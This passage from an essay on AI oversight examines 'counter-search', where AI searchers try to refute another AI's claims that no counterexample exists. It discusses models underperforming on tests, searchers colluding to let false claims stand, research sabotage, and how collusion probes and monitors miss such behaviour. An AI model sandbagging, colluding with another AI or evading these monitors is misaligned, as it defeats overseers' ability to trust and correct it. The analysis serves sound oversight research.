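Suppose a model with capability 0.8 has a bias of 0.1, and a stronger model with capability 1 has a bias of 0.4. The ideal caps are 0.8 for the weaker model and 0.6 for the stronger one. The stronger model can get the looser cap by underperforming on the test, so the overseer can't use both caps. If the biases are swapped, the caps become 0.6 for the weaker model and 0.9 for the stronger one. The stronger model would then get a tighter cap by underperforming, and the weaker one can't pass the harder test.

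Bergemann and colleagues prove the general version. If bias falls as capability rises, testing works as well as knowing the AI's capability and bias, but if bias rises with capability, testing does no better than setting a single cap for every model. The overseer therefore has to know how bias varies with capability, which nobody knows for current AI systems. Even so, one practical lesson for counter-search is that a searcher should never be penalized for doing well. If finding more planted witnesses brings tighter restrictions, a capable searcher has a reason to miss some.

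Peer scoring, another of their applications, rewards an agent when its report fits what its partner reports. In their example, a hidden state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents see the signal H. If it is 0, one agent chosen at random sees L and the other sees H. An agent that saw L knows that its partner saw H, while an agent that saw H thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its partner did too. The rule scores each report by how well the belief it implies predicts the partner's report.

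If its partner is honest, an agent earns 2/9 of a point more on average by reporting honestly, whether it saw H or L. An agent that saw H expects 5/9 of a point for reporting H and 3/9 for reporting L. An agent that saw L expects a full point for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H.

With rules like this, an overseer can in principle get agents to do anything they are capable of, but only under demanding conditions. Agents with different aims or abilities must have different expectations of their partners, and the overseer must know all those expectations. Rewards must also cost nothing and have no upper limit.

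The proof applies only to an agent whose partner is honest. If both agents always report H, the same scoring formula gives each of them 7/9 of a point every time. (This calculation is not in the paper.) That is more than the 2/3 they would average by being honest, and the overseer learns nothing about the state. A selfish agent would stop colluding, because it would earn a full point by reporting L while its partner reports H. Two copies that always act alike would have no such incentive. Bergemann and colleagues leave the design of rules that would deter collusion for future work.

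The paper also describes a way to make two agents compete by linking their rewards. Each agent names a number, and a human overseer wants both to name the true value. Suppose the true value is 50 and the agents have biases of +4 and −4, so they would otherwise name 54 and 46. Punishing disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because they could agree on a wrong number. The paper's rule infers both biases from the gap between the answers and adjusts each agent's reward to cancel its bias. With one choice of settings, the agents name 50.4 and 49.6, and the overseer can make the remaining error as small as desired.

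This result holds only if the two biases point in opposite directions and the overseer knows how one depends on the other. Colluding models have biases that point in the same direction. If both agents have a bias of +4, the same equations give 54 as both agents' answer, so there is no gap for the rule to correct. Much the same happens when a claimant and a searcher are both biased toward upholding a false claim.

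### One honest searcher among several

The overseer can also protect itself by using more searchers, as long as it doesn't let them vote. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) is the model for this. In it, a client pays two or more servers to run a program it can't run itself. The client gets the right answer if at least one server is honest, even if all the others collude. When two servers give different answers, the client has them narrow the dispute to the first step on which they differ, much as in a recursive debate, and then carries out that step itself.

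The method is practical. The paper describes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and reports tests on live cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) mentions that one of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocols is used commercially to give competing agents a reason to be truthful.

An honest server gets the right answer by running the program, so it will always disagree with a wrong one, but an honest searcher may find nothing and therefore agree with a false claim. The full guarantee carries over only when the searcher can check every case, since the claim of absence is then the result of a long computation. For any other claim, one honest searcher guarantees only its own detection probability. If it finds witnesses 80 per cent of the time and four colluding searchers never report any, the five together still refute 80 per cent of false claims, though they would refute none if the decision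 went to a majority vote.

The guarantee also depends on the judge being able to check the evidence for a flaw. If one searcher reports a flaw and four deny it, the judge can disregard the denials once it has run the input and seen it fail. But if the only evidence is an argument that the judge can't assess, it can't tell whether the lone searcher is honest or lying.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes protocols in which one party announces the result of a computation, and the result stands unless an honest party challenges it within a limited time. A deadline makes sense for a payment that has to go through. A claim that something does not exist needs no deadline, because a counterexample found a year later refutes it just as well. Without a deadline, a colluding searcher could be exposed by anyone who searches later.

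Adding searchers helps most when their reasons for colluding are unrelated. If each of three searchers has an independent 10 per cent chance of colluding, all three will collude in one case in a thousand. If the three are copies of one model, the chance that all of them collude could be close to 10 per cent.

### A safety case that depends on effort

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch a formal safety argument for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. They argue that debate training could put an upper limit on the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, provided that the model does not deliberately underperform during training. The condition matters because a debater that never raises a certain winning objection never learns to use it (the exploration hacking described earlier).

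The argument therefore needs what they call exploration guarantees, or evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. They don't yet know how to get such guarantees, and call this a major gap. One of their suggestions is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

An overseer could adapt this by freezing the claimant and continuing to train the searcher. If the searcher then refutes claims that it used to pass, its earlier empty searches were weaker evidence than they seemed, whatever the reason. If it doesn't improve, that is less informative, because a searcher that resists training wouldn't improve either. It would be better to train a second searcher from a different starting model as well.

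Even with those guarantees, the safety case covers only work in which a few mistakes can't cause serious harm, because it limits how often the AI is wrong but not which answers are wrong. An error rate of 1 per cent allows ten false claims of absence in a thousand, and if the two models collude, the searching AI could stay silent about the ten that best serve their goals.

Buhl and colleagues also worry that the judge might collude with the AI it is judging. Human judgements are expensive, so their training would use a model that simulates a human judge. A simple program that runs a proposed counterexample has no aims of its own and can't collude, which is another reason to prefer witnesses that a program can check.

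### What models have done in experiments

*Colosseum* (2026) tested whether models collude without being asked to. Two agents in a cooperative group received a private channel and ordinary instructions. In a comparison group, the pair were instructed to maximise their joint reward. The pair gained some advantage in 58 per cent of models without this instruction and in 79 per cent with it. An AI judge's ratings indicated collusion in 11 per cent of models without the instruction and in 79 per cent with it.

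*Colosseum* interprets the difference between 58 and 11 per cent as hidden collusion, but much of it could be chance. The count includes any advantage above zero, and a model with no tendency to collude might show one about half the time. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 19 models, 11 of which showed an advantage, and 19 fair coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about a third of the time. The unprompted pairs also did little harm to the group's work.

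Pricing games give stronger evidence of unprompted collusion. Each agent sets prices for a firm, and the cheaper firm sells more. Both firms profit if they keep their prices high, but either can gain by undercutting the other. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents running the model DeepSeek-R1 tended towards tacit collusion even when instructed not to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. It also reports that pairing different models does not reliably prevent collusion. Telling the searcher not to collude is therefore unlikely to be enough.

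These results come from simple laboratory markets, but *Collusion Risks* argues that real markets often make coordination easier, because the same competitors meet repeatedly and demand is predictable. The simplicity of the experiments matters even less for counter-search, which is itself a small game with fixed rules that the same few models may play many times. A more important difference is that high prices benefit both firms, as in the second row of the payoff table, so the pricing results don't show that a searcher would stay silent when it gains nothing by doing so.

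### How well monitors detect it

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested monitors that look inside the models. Most are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes. In the main task, a committee of three to eight agents discusses two options for four rounds and then votes. Some members have secret instructions to push the option the evidence doesn't support.

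Earlier work reported that such probes could separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly, but in those tests only the colluders had been instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. On this test, one published probe did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers. Their version of another detector flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. The monitors were mostly detecting the instruction, which a searcher that colludes for its own reasons would not have received.

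They also found that a rule based only on the votes was almost perfect after the vote and useless before it. A counter-search provides no such clue even afterward, because an empty result looks the same whether or not the searcher was honest.

When the agents could choose freely whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices detected 45 per cent of attempts before the vote, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases. If an overseer used an equally accurate monitor on 10,000 searches, 100 of them collusive, it would detect 45 of the 100 and raise 99 false alarms, so about two in three alarms would be false. The alarms would still be useful for deciding which searches to repeat.

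The probes did much better when Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the models and gave no instruction, ranking a colluding agent above an honest one 99.5 per cent of the time. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probes may have been picking up some other trace of that training. The probes also need access to a model's internal activity, which an overseer who rents the searcher from another company may not have.

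### The case that this is not yet a problem

Sceptics can point out that researchers usually saw little collusion unless they told models to collude. The judge in *Colosseum* rarely flagged pairs that had not been told to, and most of the colluders in Mohsin and Rahman's main experiments were following instructions. Jang and colleagues audited frontier models and found none that spontaneously held back during training. The debate experiments are stronger evidence against spontaneous collusion, because they set copies of a model against each other. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained became too hostile, when collusion would have made it too lenient.

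This is good evidence about current models in games with opposing rewards, but it is less reassuring about models that benefit from the same result. Mohsin and Rahman cite earlier reports of collusion that nobody had requested among agents trained against an overseer, AI trading agents, and agents that review each other's work. Mutual review is the closest of these to counter-search, and a company might adopt it just to save money. An overseer can easily avoid mutual review by using models that only search and never have their own claims reviewed by the models they check.

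## How different the searcher must be from the first AI

An honest searcher can still let a false claim stand if it overlooks what the claimant overlooked. Two searchers have correlated misses when they overlook the same witnesses more often than they would if their misses were unrelated. A claimant has usually searched before saying that nothing is there, so a second AI with the same blind spots will find very little that the claimant missed.

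The mathematics comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several teams separately write the same program and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. This protects against mistakes only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. The same theory describes two searchers if we replace "fails on an input" with "misses a witness".

### Two searchers with the same weaknesses

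Suppose half of all witnesses are easy and half are hard, and a searcher has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy one and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. One searcher then misses half of all witnesses. If a second searcher's misses were independent of the first's, both would miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, of them.

But if the second searcher has the same weaknesses as the first, both miss an easy witness 0.1² = 1 per cent of the time and a hard one 0.9² = 81 per cent of the time, or 41 per cent on average. If it has the opposite weaknesses, and finds 90 per cent of the witnesses that are hard for the first, both miss any witness 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of the time.

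| Searchers | Share of witnesses that all of them miss | Chance that a witness exists if they find nothing (50% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 50% | 33% |
| Two with the same weaknesses | 41% | 29% |
| Two with independent misses | 25% | 20% |
| Two with opposite weaknesses | 9% | 8% |

The second searcher with the same weaknesses hardly improves on the first. It would take 17 such searchers to do better than the two with opposite weaknesses.

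Even if the two searchers work in complete isolation, a miss by the first is a sign that the witness is hard to find, and the second will probably miss it for the same reason.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule for programs. In terms of searching, let θ(w) be the chance that a searcher drawn at random from some population misses the witness w. Two searchers drawn separately both miss w with probability θ(w)². Averaging over all witnesses gives

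P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence, which is 0.25 in the example. The second is the variance of the difficulty. For both kinds of witness, θ differs from the average of 0.5 by 0.4, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16 and the total is 0.41.

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every witness is equally hard to find. Similarly, Eckhardt and Lee prove that independently written versions of a program fail independently only if every input that occurs in practice is equally likely to cause a failure. Choosing searchers independently is therefore not enough to make their misses independent.

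Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that different methods produce. If one searcher uses method A and the other uses method B, the chance that both miss is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the same witnesses are hard for both methods to find, and negative when each method tends to find the witnesses the other misses. In the example with opposite weaknesses it is −0.16, which gives 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately using different methods (forced diversity) can in theory do better than using methods that fail independently.

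Counter-search is easier than voting because one witness that passes the judge's check is enough. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide methods among versions for certain systems that need only one success, but found no simple answer for a two-out-of-three vote. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies a closely related model to combinations of fault-finding techniques, which are more like counter-search. The benefit again depended on how good each technique was and how its misses related to the others'.

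By the same arithmetic, a searcher's detection probability depends on which witnesses the claimant tends to miss. Suppose the claimant is the first searcher in the example, and it has honestly looked and found nothing. If a witness exists, there is now a 90 per cent chance that it is a hard one. A second searcher with the same weaknesses will find it only 18 per cent of the time, and one with opposite weaknesses will find it 82 per cent of the time. Both would score 50 per cent on an ordinary set of planted witnesses, so that score wouldn't help the overseer choose between them.

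### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known experiment on whether independent work produces independent failures. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

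Individually, the programs were very reliable. They failed on about 7 cases in 10,000 on average, and six never failed. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

In some pairs, one program failed on almost every case that the other did. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million cases, so chance would have produced less than one joint failure on average.

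The shared mistakes came from parts of the problem that are easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Even a participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

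Having three of the programs vote still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about 0.000001.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), Avizienis describes a development process with requirements for diversity and rules for communication and for isolating the teams. The critics called the students' process casual and the problem too small. They also cited their own experiment with six programming languages, in which they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

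Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), which is also the source for most of the criticisms given here. They pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input without having identical faults. Some of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. They found no statistical test of independence in the UCLA papers. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 programs from four universities and had also rejected independence.

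Knight and Leveson had the stronger evidence on independence, but the wider question of whether diversity is worth its cost remained open. Popov and Strigini report in *Reliability of Diverse Systems* that opponents of diversity think better engineering of a single version would achieve as much, while supporters say this is unproven.

Two searchers can miss the same bug for different reasons. One may never try an empty input, while the other tries one but misreads the output. An overseer who checked their logs for a shared mistake would find none.

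### Do language models fail together?

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the idea again. Independent versions may be even harder to get from models than from students, because models from different companies can have much in common.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which had 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so chance would give 33 per cent. On the other, which had 349 models and usually more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with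 13 per cent by chance.

Choosing a model from another company made less difference than one might hope. On the first leaderboard, agreement was only 2.2 points higher when two models came from the same company, but about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy. On the second leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 points higher for a shared company, 7.6 for a shared base architecture and about 5 for the same rise in accuracy. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

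*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Its measure of similarity is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and rises towards 1 as the two models' answers become more alike.

They also tested nine models as judges of other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice version of the test. A searcher that resembles the claimant might therefore accept the claimant's mistakes too readily.

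More recent models show the same problem. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, warn that neither provider nor architecture ensures independence, though they cite the two earlier papers for this and don't test it themselves. They looked for a better predictor of shared errors among 38 models. For each pair of models, they measured how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' answers to open-ended questions, after removing the effect of which characters each model uses. Then they checked how often the pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

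Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten. On a scale where 0 means no more than chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, which is still above chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing, as shared failure was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least. The compression measure is still only a weak guide, since its rank correlation with shared failure was −0.22 after adjusting for ability and meaning, or about 5 per cent of the variation.

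However, some evidence suggests that a different model can be a useful checker without being larger. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then used a second model to calculate how improbable the words of the answer were. An improbable answer is more likely to be wrong. They scored the method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

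On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.896 when it checked a model of the same size from the OLMo family, and 0.841 when it checked a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Across the pairs on this test, the gap in accuracy between the two models didn't predict how well the check worked. However, the two 7-billion-parameter models differed in ability, with Qwen answering 72 per cent of the questions correctly and OLMo 56 per cent.

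Ability mattered more on trivia questions without supporting text. When a small Llama model gave the answers, a larger Llama scored 0.938 as the checker, while the less accurate Qwen model scored 0.738 despite coming from another family. All of these models had at most 8 billion parameters. They also checked existing answers, which is easier than searching for missing ones.

### What shared wrong answers leave out

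Agreement on wrong answers is only indirect evidence about searching, because it measures which mistake two models make when both fail. In a search, what counts is how often both fail. Here are two imaginary pairs on a test of 100 questions, with each model wrong on 20:

| | Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong | First model's errors that the second gets right |
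|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 16 of 20 |
| Pair 2 | 20 | 7 | 35% | None |

Pair 1 looks worse on the measure that Kim and colleagues used, but its errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and the second model correctly answers most of the questions the first gets wrong. In pair 2, the second model correctly answers none of the questions the first gets wrong, although the two agree on a wrong answer hardly more often than chance would predict. Pair 2 is much worse for a counter-search, where the second model has to find what the first missed. Agreement on wrong answers doesn't help to judge a pair there, because two searchers that find nothing have no wrong answers to compare.

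Tieman and Markou's measure rises both when two models fail together more often and when they choose the same wrong answer more often. Tieman and Markou say it would help to separate the two.

Searching also differs from answering multiple-choice questions. Those questions often include a tempting wrong option, which can draw many models to the same answer, while a searcher gets no list of possible witnesses. A searcher with hours to work can abandon a wrong first idea, but a model that has chosen an option usually can't change it. Shared habits might therefore matter less in a long search, or they might matter more if they lead both searchers to give up on the same approaches.

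Research audits are closer to counter-search. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that pooling two human audits raised the average score for identifying flaws from 21.9 to 33.9 per cent. Pooling every audit of each project (three to six) raised it to 47.0 per cent.

### Ways to make a searcher different

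The easiest change is to use another company's model. This is worth doing, but Kim and colleagues found small effects, so an overseer shouldn't count searches by two companies' models as independent. Different training data should matter more, because a model trained on thousands of proofs about graphs will have learned counterexamples that are missing from another model's data. However, companies rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to choose a model on that basis.

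A searcher's weaknesses may depend more on its tools than on who made it. A model that can only reason in words may never find a witness that takes a million calculations to find, while the same model with a Python interpreter could find it in a minute. Tieman and Markou argue that a comparison should cover the whole system, including its tools, instructions and memory, but they tested the models without any of these.

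The most direct way to give the two AIs opposite weaknesses is to have them search by different methods. Random inputs would almost never set off the traps hidden in some of the contest programs, but a searcher that reads the code would see them at once. If a bug appears only after thousands of operations in an unusual order, reading the code may be hopeless, while random testing may work. In contrast, Knight and Leveson's students were different people, but they all wrote a program from the same document, so they found the same parts hard.

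Some changes look larger than they are. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which the programmers worked from specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three specifications, so Knight and Leveson called the specifications' independence "syntactic only". An overseer who rewords a prompt three times may likewise carry the same misunderstanding of the claim into each version. It would be better to have somebody else restate the claim from the saved original, and to judge any witness against the original wording.

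The searcher's starting assumptions can differ too. An overseer could tell one searcher to assume that a witness exists and work out what it must look like, and ask another to try to prove the claim and report the first step that fails. With Euler's formula, the failed proof leads to 1681, while a searcher that assumes a witness exists might try multiples of 41. Instructions alone may not be enough, though, since the robot agents that had to try three distinct strategies mostly varied the first one.

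It is harder to settle whether the searcher should see the claimant's reasoning. The reasoning can point to the witness, but a searcher that finds it persuasive will tend to miss what the claimant missed. None of these studies measured which effect is larger in a counter-search. Since a model is easy to copy, the overseer can give one copy the claim alone and another the claim with the reasoning. The two copies then have different information even if they are otherwise identical.

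### One strong searcher or two weak ones

A searcher that differs from the first AI is useful only if it is also good at finding witnesses. Together, two searchers can find at most the sum of what each finds alone. If each finds 30 per cent of witnesses, they find at most 60 per cent between them, and only if they never find the same one. If their misses are independent, they find 51 per cent. A single searcher that finds 70 per cent does better than both together, however different they are.

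In the robot study, the five weaker models never succeeded in thousands of combined attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 alone could do every kind of task on the list.

The comparison can't separate how much of Opus 5.5's advantage came from strength and how much from a different approach, because Opus 5.5 is both stronger than Qwen3.8-27B and from another family. Qwen3.8-27B nearly always succeeded once it had Opus 5.5's strategies, so it could carry out the methods but hadn't found them on its own. The reason could be a lack of ability or a tendency to keep trying the same kinds of approach. A model from another family with about the same overall success rate as Qwen3.8-27B would have been a better test.

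The claimant's own search also affects the choice. Suppose the claimant finds 90 per cent of easy witnesses and 10 per cent of hard ones, as before, and the overseer can add only one more searcher. The candidates are a stronger model that works like the claimant and a weaker model with a different method.

| Witnesses | Stronger, similar model finds | Weaker, different model finds |
|---|---|---|
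| Easy for the claimant | 99% | 10% |
| Hard for the claimant | 30% | 60% |
| All witnesses | 64.5% | 35% |
| Those the claimant missed | 36.9% | 55% |

The stronger model is the better choice if the claimant didn't search. But if the claimant searched well, nine in ten of the witnesses it missed are hard ones, which the weaker model is more likely to find. This result depends on the figures. If the stronger model found 70 per cent of the hard witnesses, it would be the better choice in both cases.

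Strong models can still be the better choice, even though more capable models have been found to make more similar mistakes. Suppose two strong models each miss 10 per cent of witnesses, and the second misses half of what the first misses. Their misses are heavily correlated, but only 5 per cent of witnesses escape both. If two weak models each miss 40 per cent, with no correlation, 16 per cent escape both. The correlation does mean that the second strong model adds less than its own record suggests.

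### Estimating what both searchers missed

Comparing two searches can sometimes give an estimate of how much is left to find. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

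It can't help with a single claim of absence, because the first witness refutes the claim and an empty search gives nothing to compare. But it can help with a large batch of claims. Suppose two searchers test the same batch. If the first refutes a claims, the second refutes b, and both refute m of the same ones, the estimated number of false claims in the batch is a × b / m. Subtracting the claims that at least one searcher refuted gives an estimate of the false claims that both missed:

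(a − m)(b − m) / m.

The calculation assumes that each searcher misses claims independently of the other. Suppose 200 claims are false, 100 with easy witnesses and 100 with hard ones, and each searcher refutes 100 of the 200.

| Searchers | Refuted by both | Estimated false claims that both missed | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weaknesses | 82 | 4 | 82 |
| Independent misses | 50 | 50 | 50 |
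| Opposite weaknesses | 18 | 374 | 18 |

If the two searchers have the same weaknesses, the estimate is far too low. They keep refuting the same easy claims, and the large overlap suggests that they have found nearly everything, even though 82 false claims remain. If they have opposite weaknesses, the estimate is too high, because the small overlap suggests that the batch contains many false claims neither has found.

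Two language models are more likely to share weaknesses than to have opposite ones, so an overseer should usually read the estimate as a minimum. Sorting the claims by difficulty first would improve the estimate. Among the easy claims in the first row, each searcher refutes 90 and both refute 81, which gives the right answer, 90 × 90 / 81 = 100. Among the hard ones, each refutes 10 and both refute 1, which also gives the right answer, 10 × 10 / 1 = 100. But the second figure depends on a single shared refutation. With two, the estimate would have been 50, and with none, there would have been no estimate. Sorting also requires the overseer to know which claims are hard before anyone has refuted them.

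### Measuring how different a searcher is

If the overseer plants the witnesses itself, it knows the total and doesn't have to estimate it. It can have the claimant search for them first, under the same conditions and without knowing where they are, and then check which of the witnesses the claimant missed are found by each candidate searcher.

Suppose there are 100 planted witnesses and the claimant finds 60. The overseer then tries three candidates.

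| Candidate | Planted witnesses found | Found by the candidate but not the claimant | Share of the claimant's 40 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second run of the claimant | 60 | 4 | 10% |
| Another company's model, same method | 65 | 6 | 15% |
| Weaker model, different method | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The other company's model finds the most in total, but it finds hardly more of what the claimant missed than a second run of the claimant does. The second run is a useful comparison because luck alone will produce a few new finds. The claimant missed 40 items, and the exact 95 per cent interval for the share found is 6 to 30 per cent for the other company's model and 43 to 75 per cent for the weaker model, so the weaker model almost certainly adds more.

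The last column gives the detection probability to use when the claimant has already searched. Suppose that, after the claimant's search, there is still an even chance that a witness exists. That chance falls to 29 per cent if the weaker model then finds nothing, but only to 46 per cent if the other company's model finds nothing. An overseer who used each model's total instead would get 38 per cent for the weaker model and 26 per cent for the other company's, and would wrongly choose the other company's model.

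The overseer can choose a third searcher in the same way, by testing candidates on the 16 planted witnesses that both the claimant and the weaker model missed. If no candidate finds any of the 16, the overseer can study what these witnesses have in common and design a new search method for that kind.
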